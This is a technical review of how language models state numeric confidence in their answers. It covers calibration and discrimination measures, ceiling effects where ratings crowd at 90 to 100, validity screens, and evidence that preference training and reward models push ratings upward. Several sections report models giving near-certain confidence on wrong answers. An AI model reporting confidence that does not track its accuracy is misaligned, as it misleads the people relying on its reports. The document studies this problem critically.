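# Asking language models for numeric confidence: ceiling effects and the design of response scales

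## What stated confidence is and what it should do

Stated confidence is what a large language model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It can be a number, a word or a label, but the usual request is for a number from 0 to 100. This adds only a few words to the output and needs no access to the model's internals, so the same request works on a commercial service and on a small model running on a laptop. The numbers crowd near the top of the scale. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported that the models it examined mostly gave numbers between 80 and 100, even for wrong answers.

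### Asking for the number

The simplest method is to ask for the answer and the confidence rating in the same reply. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared 17 prompts on 11 models. Its baseline prompt told the model to add "a confidence score in percentage" after the answer and gave a two-line template to fill in. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, also asks for the answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% together. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of that benchmark, kept the official prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Thinking.

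Other researchers ask for confidence after the model has answered. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) specifies a 0% to 100% scale in a second turn and then asks, "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate call that includes the original question, the model's earlier answer and, for models that reason in writing first, that reasoning. Xiong and colleagues also tried presenting the answer in a new chat as only a "possible answer", so that nothing marked it as the model's own.

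It is unclear whether asking for an answer and a confidence rating works better in one turn or two. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested both on that year's ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for one guess per trivia question, the calibration error (roughly, the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.068 in one turn and 0.131 in two. When it asked for two guesses, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.050 and 0.047. Asking for confidence before the model has worked on the problem does seem to be a mistake, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the ratings Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before solving problems separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.500 on a measure where 1 is perfect). Its ratings after solving them scored 0.791.

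### What people do with the number

One use of stated confidence is to decide when a model should withhold an answer or hand the question to a person. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026), the operator picks a threshold, accepts the answers whose confidence reaches it, and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers are accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Shen tested eleven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, looking for thresholds that would guarantee a risk of at most 20%. Shen found one for only three of the 22 pairs of model and test. For a 10% limit there were none, partly because each guarantee was based on a sample of only 200 questions.

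Where mistakes have a price, the threshold follows from it. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. If p is the chance that the model's decision is right, and reviewers catch every error they see, a review pays for itself when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, any answer with a probability of being correct below 0.90 should go to a person. This rule is reliable only if nine in ten answers with a stated confidence of 90 are correct.

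A third use is to show the number to the person who asked the question, but even a good number may not help them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is. In the same project's survey of 1,000 American users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. An experiment with 5,151 people then found that confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how people judged a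 response, and that the effect disappeared once they learned whether the response was right.

### Calibration and discrimination

These uses need two different properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that 70% of the answers given a confidence of 70 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. The cost rule above needs calibration because it compares p with a fixed number. An operator who wants to discard wrong answers and keep correct ones needs discrimination.

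The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Zero is perfect. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out. With c⁺ for the confidence of the correct answer and c⁻ for that of the wrong one,

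AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The half point for ties will matter a good deal, since a crowded scale produces mostly ties.

Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the standard example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that is always wrong and always reports 0%, which gives it a calibration error of zero. In the reverse case, a model writes 100 on each of its 80 correct answers and 99 on each of its 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.198. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so raising them all by the same amount does not change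 it, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Real models come close to these extremes. In Shen's data, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 89.2% of a school science test correctly. Its ECE was only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, practically chance. On a second test, built around common misconceptions, the same model had a much worse ECE (0.262) but a better AUROC (0.640). Which of these two confidence signals is preferable depends on how the number will be used.

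When a model's confidence scores only weakly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, you would also have to withhold 52% of the correct ones. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it becomes negligible only at about 0.95 or higher.

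### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both properties in one figure. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the true chance of being right is q and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that no one can improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

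Yang and colleagues set out how the score splits into three terms, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Let each group b contain the answers with the same stated confidence, and let a be the overall accuracy:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(acc_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term, reliability, is like ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and zero is again perfect. The second term, resolution, is subtracted because higher resolution is better. It grows as the groups' accuracies spread out around the average. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right.

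Because of that last term, a low Brier score is weak evidence of good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 commercial models by Brier score and describes this as a calibration ranking. Its baseline is a guesser who picks among four options at random and always reports 25% confidence, which earns a score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, so they clearly have a problem with confidence. The ranking is harder to interpret among the better models, because a more accurate model gets a smaller uncertainty term and may rank higher for that reason.

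### One hundred answers

An invented example shows how the measures work on a crowded scale. A model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and uses only two confidence values. It gives 90 of its answers a confidence of 95, and 76 of those are correct. It gives the other 10 a confidence of 80, and 4 of those are correct.

Accuracy is 76/90, or 0.844, at a stated confidence of 95 and 4/10, or 0.40, at 80. ECE is therefore 0.9 × 0.106 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.135. For AUROC, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 6 = 456 pairs and the lower in 4 × 14 = 56. The other 1,088 are ties, which count as half each and contribute 544. AUROC is therefore (456 + 544) / 1,600 = 0.625.

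The obvious fix is recalibration, which replaces each stated value with the accuracy observed at that value, so every 95 becomes 0.844 and every 80 becomes 0.40. The table compares the recalibrated values with the original ones and with a constant 0.80.

| Confidence used | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (95 or 80) | 0.135 | 0.625 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.168 |
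| Recalibrated (0.844 or 0.40) | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.142 |
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |

The uncertainty term is 0.160 in every row. The model's numbers have a worse Brier score than the constant, even though they carry some information that the constant lacks. Recalibration brings ECE to zero on these hundred answers, though some error would remain on new questions, and it does not change AUROC. Shen proves more generally that coverage, risk and AUROC do not change under any relabelling that always maps a higher value to a higher value, because any threshold on the new scale keeps exactly the answers that some threshold on the old scale kept.

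If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.90. Using the stated numbers, the operator reviews the ten answers at 80 and accepts the rest, including 14 errors, at a total cost of 150. After recalibration no answer reaches 0.90, so a person reviews all hundred and the cost falls to 100. A signal that identified the 20 wrong answers would have reduced it to 20. Recalibration is therefore well worth doing, but it cannot separate the 14 errors at 95 from the 76 correct answers with the same stated confidence.

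Training a model to report better numbers can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier penalty. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve, because the model shifted weight among a few dominant confidence values.

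### When high confidence is a ceiling effect

A ceiling effect is the crowding of responses at or near the top of a scale, so that different cases receive the same value. The example shows a ceiling effect, with 90 of its 100 ratings at 95 or higher. High ratings alone do not make a ceiling effect. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of a hundred questions correctly, it should report 95 every time, and no information is lost. If it is instead certain to get 90 of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other ten, it will still get about 95 right. Reporting 95 every time will still look perfectly calibrated, but a person reading the ratings won't be able to see which ten questions to check. ECE can be small in both situations, so a small ECE is not enough to distinguish them.

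Harder questions help show whether a model's level of stated confidence is justified, because justified confidence falls when accuracy falls. In Shen's study, stated confidence hardly fell, with the median staying between 0.80 and 1.00 while accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 91.8% across models and tests. Larger models were better calibrated, but only because, in Shen's words, "accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level".

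Differences in accuracy can also distort a comparison by Brier score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that a model with accuracy a that reports the same confidence q on every question scores q² + a(1 − 2q). With q at 0.95, the score improves from 0.183 on a test where the model is right 80% of the time to 0.048 on one where it is right 95% of the time, even though its stated confidence is the same.

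### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Stated confidence is one of several signals an evaluator can use. Another is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or fragment of text, before writing it. These token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, and for ordinary sentences they mostly reflect wording. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. A common way to address the wording problem is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the token probabilities.

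The third signal needs no numbers from the model. The evaluator asks the same question M times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of replies that agree with the answer under test. This requires about M times as much computation as asking once. The share also measures how often the model gives that answer, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) stress in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that equating this frequency with the model's degree of belief is an assumption.

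The evidence on which signal is best is mixed. Tian and colleagues found ChatGPT's stated confidence better calibrated on trivia than agreement among ten samples, with an ECE of 0.068 against 0.140. Matta and colleagues found the opposite on harder factual questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. Agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.596 for the true-or-false probability and 0.559 for stated confidence, and it also had the smallest calibration error. The studies differ in both model and question difficulty, so it is hard to say which accounts for the reversal.

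Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, suggest that the choice of measure matters too. They compared the signals on the same 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They collected stated confidence as one of five verbal labels and converted it to probabilities. It had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of the questions, and the converted confidence stayed close to that average, much like the constant 0.80 in the table. Anyone choosing by ECE alone would have picked stated confidence, although it was worse at finding the errors.

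## Checking whether the responses have hit a ceiling

A small calibration error can hide a ceiling effect, so it makes sense to look at the ratings before computing any score. Xiong and colleagues did this in 2023 for four models on grade-school maths problems. The ratings clustered between 80 and 100 and were often multiples of five, which the researchers thought might come from imitating how people talk about confidence. When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step first, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the ratings were no help in finding the wrong answers.

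### Six checks on the raw ratings

A check for a ceiling should start by confirming that the ratings came from the model. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The program that read the replies filled in a 50 wherever it found no rating, and for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B it did so on 980 of 1,500 questions. Cacioli at first treated these 50s as the model's own ratings and reported an oddly erratic signal with an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 genuine ratings the AUROC is 0.800, though those questions aren't a random sample of the 1,500. The program also misread DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that sometimes wrote one confidence in the middle of its reasoning and another at the end, by recording the earlier one. On the 82 questions where the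 two differed, the earlier ratings averaged 82.0 and the later ones 87.4.

The table lists six checks to run on clean ratings. The last column shows the results for the hundred invented answers from the previous section, where 76 of the 90 answers rated 95 were correct, as were 4 of the 10 rated 80.

| Check | What to compute | Result for the 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Number of answers at each value | 90 at 95, 10 at 80 |
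| Top-three share | Share of answers at the three most common values | 100% |
| Distinct values | How many different values appear | 2 |
| Entropy | −Σ f_v × log₂ f_v, with f_v the share of answers at value v | 0.47 bits |
| Ceiling rate | Share of answers at 95 or above | 90% |
| Accuracy at the most common value | Share correct there, next to overall accuracy | 84.4%, next to 80% |

The number of distinct values, which Merdjanovska and colleagues also count, can be misleading because a model may use twenty different numbers but give only a few of them in nearly all its responses. Dai and Wang found that three values cover 78% to 92% of responses. Entropy reflects both the number of values and how evenly the model uses them. It is zero when every answer has the same rating and 6.66 bits when all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are equally common. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives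 an effective number of values, about 1.4 in the example. Random ratings would also have high entropy, so high entropy doesn't guarantee that the ratings are good.

The last check needs an answer key. If accuracy at the most common value is about the same as overall accuracy, a rating at that value tells you almost nothing about the answer. Crowding at one value also limits how good the AUROC can be. Suppose a share c of the correct answers and a share e of the wrong ones have the same rating. Every pair drawn from those two groups is a tie, so

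AUROC ≤ 1 − ½ × c × e

In the example, c is 76/80 and e is 14/20, so the limit is about 0.67. The model's actual AUROC of 0.625 is not far below it.

### A preregistered study of small models

The most direct test of the ceiling in small models is a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). It gave 524 trivia questions to seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. All ran in compressed form on a consumer graphics card and always output the most likely next token. The prompt told them to answer and then "state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100."

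On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher. This ceiling rate ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models and was above 87% for six of the seven. Most of the models were only 59% to 76% accurate, so their high ratings were not justified. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Unreadable ratings were more common on correct answers (18.8%) than on wrong ones (10.1%), but treating them as showing no variation raised the average ceiling rate only to 92.7%.

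Cacioli also found that the seven models' average confidence on a question correlated with the question's difficulty (0.50). Cacioli takes this to mean that the models have information about their own uncertainty which is lost when they write it down as a number. This seems a little too strong, because the correlation was calculated from the written numbers, so they evidently contain some of that information, at least after averaging over seven models. Token probabilities hardly predicted the stated confidence, which isn't surprising given how little the stated confidence varied. Within the DeepSeek model, longer reasoning went with lower confidence, even after allowing for the question's difficulty (a correlation of −0.36).

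The second arm of the study replaced the percentage with ten labelled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and told the models not to explain. Ratings at the ceiling nearly disappeared, but accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% for five of the seven models. A sixth scored 25.4% on the 13.5% of its replies that were readable. The last, Llama 3.1, stayed at 65.2%, though only 30.7% of its replies were readable.

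Cacioli suggests that the ten-class format, the labels or the ban on reasoning may be the cause. The prompt asks for a class "based on how likely the answer above is to be correct" but doesn't ask for an answer to the trivia question, so a simpler explanation may be that many models returned only a class. Either way, the result is very weak evidence about whether labels work better than numbers.

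### The validity screen, step by step

Personality questionnaires often include a check for people who tick "true" on everything, and psychologists look at it before they interpret any other score. Cacioli adapted the idea to confidence ratings. The version in the trivia study works like this:

1. Call a rating of 50 or more high and anything lower low. Count the answers in four cells: high and correct, high and wrong, low and correct, low and wrong.
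2. If there are fewer than three distinct ratings, or more than 95% of them are on one side of the cut, the signal is Invalid and the screen stops.
3. If any cell has fewer than five answers, the data are Insufficient.
4. Compute Fp, the share of correct answers with low confidence. The signal is Invalid if Fp is at least 0.50 and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 0.40.
5. Compute L, the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The signal is Invalid if L is at least 0.95 and the lower end of its interval is above 0.90.
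6. Compute RBS = Fp − (1 − L). A positive value means that low ratings are more common on correct answers than on wrong ones. The signal is Invalid if RBS is above 0.05 and its interval excludes zero.

A signal that crosses a threshold without meeting the condition on the interval is Indeterminate, and one that crosses none is Valid.

All seven models failed at step 2. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never gave a rating below 50 in more than 500 answers. Their output is constant only after the cut at 50, although Cacioli describes it as a constant. Every model in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.527 on its original ratings, whereas constant ratings would give exactly 0.5.

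The hundred invented answers also fail the screen. All of their ratings are above 50, so the high cells hold 80 correct and 20 wrong answers and the low cells are empty. If the screen had continued, L would be 20/20 and Fp 0/80. The AUROC is still 0.625, entirely because of the difference between ratings of 95 and 80, which a cut at 50 ignores. With the cut at 90, L is 14/20 = 0.70, Fp is 4/80 = 0.05 and RBS is −0.25, none of them near a threshold. The example would still fail the rule about distinct values, but that rule is hard to defend, because the model in the previous section that wrote 100 on every correct answer and 99 on every wrong one would also fail it despite a perfect AUROC.

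*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures. Every estimate was at least 50% and the average was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine conjectures (10.3%). A cut at 50% puts all 87 estimates in the high group, yet they were informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4.8% of the conjectures it rated in the 50s and three of the eight it rated in the 80s. With only nine successes, these figures are rough, but a researcher deciding how to allocate computing time would do well to start with the highest-rated conjectures. Nearly half of the estimates were in the 50s, so this isn't a ceiling effect, but the April screen would still have called it Invalid.

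So the cut at 50 tests only whether 50 would work as a threshold for accepting answers, not whether the ratings contain information. For most models, that threshold would not work.

### Is a nearly constant signal useless?

In reply to the point about AUROC, Cacioli argues that when most ratings are at the ceiling, the ranking depends on the few that aren't, and that "a deployment system cannot act on a signal identical for 97% of inputs". Rescaling the ratings later cannot recover differences that were missing from the model's output.

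Whether this is right depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. When an error cost ten times as much as a review, reviewing all of the hundred answers was cheapest, so the ratings made no difference, as Cacioli would expect. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 5, accepting everything and reviewing everything each cost 100. Reviewing only the ten answers rated 80 costs 10, and the 14 errors left among the others cost 70, for a total of 80. The ratings then save 20, although 90% of them are identical. At a ceiling rate of 97%, only three answers in a hundred could be singled out for review, so the possible saving would be smaller.

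### Twenty frontier models and a correction

Cacioli also ran the screen on 20 frontier models. The first version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), from April 2026, classified four models as Invalid and two as Indeterminate, and described the Invalid ones as more confident, on average, when they were wrong. Cacioli withdrew those results in the November version, which corrected the count to one Invalid, four Indeterminate and 15 Valid.

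The biggest mistake was that the software logged DeepSeek-R1's refusals to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions as answers that the model stood by, and then marked them wrong. Cacioli also withdrew the evidence that the screen predicts how useful a signal is for withholding answers, because the screen and the outcome came from the same responses. The trivia study had cited that evidence in support of the screen, but the study's ceiling rates and AUROC values don't depend on it.

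The November rules drop step 2 and the minimum of five answers per cell. Each rate now needs at least ten answers in its denominator, and a signal is Valid only if the whole interval for RBS is below zero, which requires some evidence that confidence follows correctness. A model that is highly confident on all of its errors can be rated Invalid only if it makes at least 35. The hundred invented answers include only 20 errors, so under these rules they are Indeterminate at a cut of 50. At a cut of 90 they are Valid, because the interval for RBS runs from about −0.47 to −0.08.

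The 20-model test did not ask for numeric confidence. Each model answered 452 two-choice questions and then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer, with "keep" counting as high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 was classed as Invalid because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which is the opposite of a ceiling effect. Of the four Indeterminate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27. Both seem to report high confidence whether or not they are right, but they made too few errors to confirm this. The other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no detectable link between withdrawing an answer and getting it wrong.

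These verdicts are not very stable. When Cacioli reran the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models kept their verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also settled most of the new rules after seeing the same data, so they have not yet had an independent test.

The verdicts also don't carry over to numeric ratings. Three Gemma 3 models were Valid on the keep-or-withdraw question, but their 0–100 ratings on MMLU had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57. The numeric ratings of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen model had AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.769. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two formats was practically zero (−0.07). Anyone using the screen should therefore run it with the exact prompt and threshold they intend to use in deployment.

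### Numeric ratings from frontier models

Cacioli also applied the November screen to numeric ratings from the 33 models in the atlas. The median model gave 90 or more on 91% of the MMLU questions. 24 of the 33 models were Invalid with the cut at 50, while 28 or 29 were Valid with the cut between 90 and 95, where the models' ratings fall on both sides. A Valid result at such a high cut doesn't mean much by itself, though. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

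High ratings on MMLU are partly justified, since the best models in the atlas answered about 95% of the questions correctly. But Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of the questions and was right on only 38.8%. Its AUROC was 0.498, the lowest of the 33 models, while GPT-5.4 had 0.649 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest at 0.806. A single AUROC per model can also hide large differences between subjects. In an incomplete run of 981 questions, Cacioli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had an AUROC of 0.889 on professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science.

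Comparing model generations in the atlas also shows that AUROC can rise for different reasons. It rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. On the questions that Opus 4.1 confidently got wrong and Opus 4.5 also got wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2, so the newer model was better at assigning lower confidence to its mistakes. AUROC rose more from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, from 0.565 to 0.771, but mostly because the newer model correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its confidence still averaged 90.8.

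Results for models from the summer of 2026 are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs as question-answering agents and found that they routinely gave ratings of 90 to 100, though their accuracy was far lower. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings were in that range, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy. Most models tested in June were overconfident on that task, Llama 4 Maverick by 29 points. The two findings on GPT-5.6 Sol needn't conflict, because the tasks differ and a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its ratings hardly vary. Even among the July models in the portrait study, confidence was at most 12.4 points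 higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports the lowest median ECEs across tasks for three Anthropic models, with 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models in the comparison were all above 0.157. ECE alone can't rule out a ceiling, as GPT-4's results on the maths problems showed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that two of their 15 models had a lower Brier score than a human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

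### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record comes from Scale AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark and publishes accuracy and calibration error for each model. The error is a root-mean-square figure, meaning that it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the root. It can't be smaller than the ECE for the same groups, which in turn can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gives a rough upper limit on a model's average rating:

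average confidence ≤ accuracy + calibration error

The table applies this to results for *Humanity's Last Exam* from May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | about 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | about 82 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | about 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | about 83 |
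| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | about 91 |

By late November 2026, the leading entry for *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20 points, so its average confidence can't have been much above 67, and its ratings can't be clustered at 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same accuracy as the runner-up, but its error is about what a model would get by writing 97 every time.

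Calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* have fallen considerably since its release, when they were above 80 points and accuracy was below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports clearly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. In August 2025, the most accurate model on the benchmark had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50 points. Part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone, since a model that always gives a confidence of 95 has an error of 85 points at 10% accuracy and 50 points at 45%.

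The benchmark probably also exaggerates overconfidence compared with everyday use. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly, so the set favours questions those models got wrong, including ones they got wrong with high confidence. This selection should matter less for later models that make different mistakes, but it may explain some of the early 80-point errors.

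## Why the numbers pile up near the top

Gemma 3 1B rated almost every MMLU answer at 100 even though most were wrong, so accuracy can't explain the high ratings. Researchers have attributed them to the text that models learn from, the rewards used in later training, and the way a prompt presents the answer. These causes can act together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

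### Number habits learned from text

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so when a prompt calls for a percentage, the model is initially more likely to give one that people write often. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted percentages in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Stock phrases such as "95% confidence interval" may account for part of the spike at 95%.

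Models may also favor round numbers because they imitate human writing. According to linguistic research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people treat multiples of five as round and use them when they don't need to be exact or don't know the exact value. "65%" usually means roughly 65%, whereas "52%" suggests that the speaker has worked it out. A model that imitates such text would rarely write 52. Models also keep to round numbers when the scale has an unusual range, which fits this explanation.

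Text habits explain less well why the ratings are so high. The Pile has a spike at 50% too, but models seldom give a confidence of 50. People also don't often write "100%" to express certainty. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from question-and-answer posts, *Navigating the Grey Area* found 44 with a negation, as in "never be 100% accurate", and only three that expressed complete certainty. A model that had learned when people write "100%", and not just how often, would be unlikely to put it after a doubtful answer.

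Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace confidence ratings back to particular training texts. For each test question they retrieved ten content texts, which shared words with the question and answer, and ten confidence texts, which shared words with the confidence request and the number. They estimated each text's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would change the model with the direction that would make the model's own answer and rating more likely. The ratio of cases where the content texts had more influence to cases where the confidence texts did was 1.42 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter one, so generic texts about confidence usually had more influence on the larger model.

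The researchers conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it. When they left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed (1.41 and 0.75). They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means we can't learn much from the measure about why a model wrote 95 and not 60.

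If the ceiling effect came mainly from patterns in the training text, base models, which are trained only to predict text, should give ratings near the top as often as chatbots that have had further training.

### Preference training and other rewards

Most chatbots go through a further stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. If confident answers get higher scores, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

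Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor high stated confidence. They attached a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and from 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was the rejected one in its original pair. The researchers also compared two chatbots with their versions from before preference training. The earlier versions spread their ratings over a 0–10 scale, while the chatbots' ratings clustered near the top.

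Their calibration results are less clear. The paper describes ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration, but when Llama 3 8B answered directly, ECE fell on four of the six datasets. On a test of common-sense questions, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, so the improvement could come entirely from accuracy rising toward a fixed level of confidence.

In a more telling variant of the experiment, Leng and colleagues added confidence requests to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the reward model scored the numbers too. Across six datasets, the AUROC of Llama's ratings was between 0.52 and 0.61 before training and between 0.50 and 0.52 after it. When they used a corrected reward model, which scores bad responses lower if they state high confidence, ECE was lower on all six datasets, for example 0.121 instead of 0.222 on the common-sense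 questions. Only the reward model differed between these two runs, so this is good evidence that a biased reward model can push ratings to the ceiling. How often this happens in practice is harder to say, because ordinary training prompts may rarely include confidence requests.

Later work suggests that training can raise a model's confidence even without a human preference for assured answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways. Ordinary supervised training gave good calibration. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses,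 both made it worse. The rejected responses were random wrong labels or, for maths and trivia, empty strings, so nothing in the pairs favoured an assured tone.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two families of open models through successive training stages and found that preference tuning and correctness rewards multiplied confident errors by a factor of up to 13.7. It measured the probability of the generated text, not a written rating, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence. Still, the results suggest a broader cause than a preference for confident wording, since training for any kind of reward may narrow a model's output.

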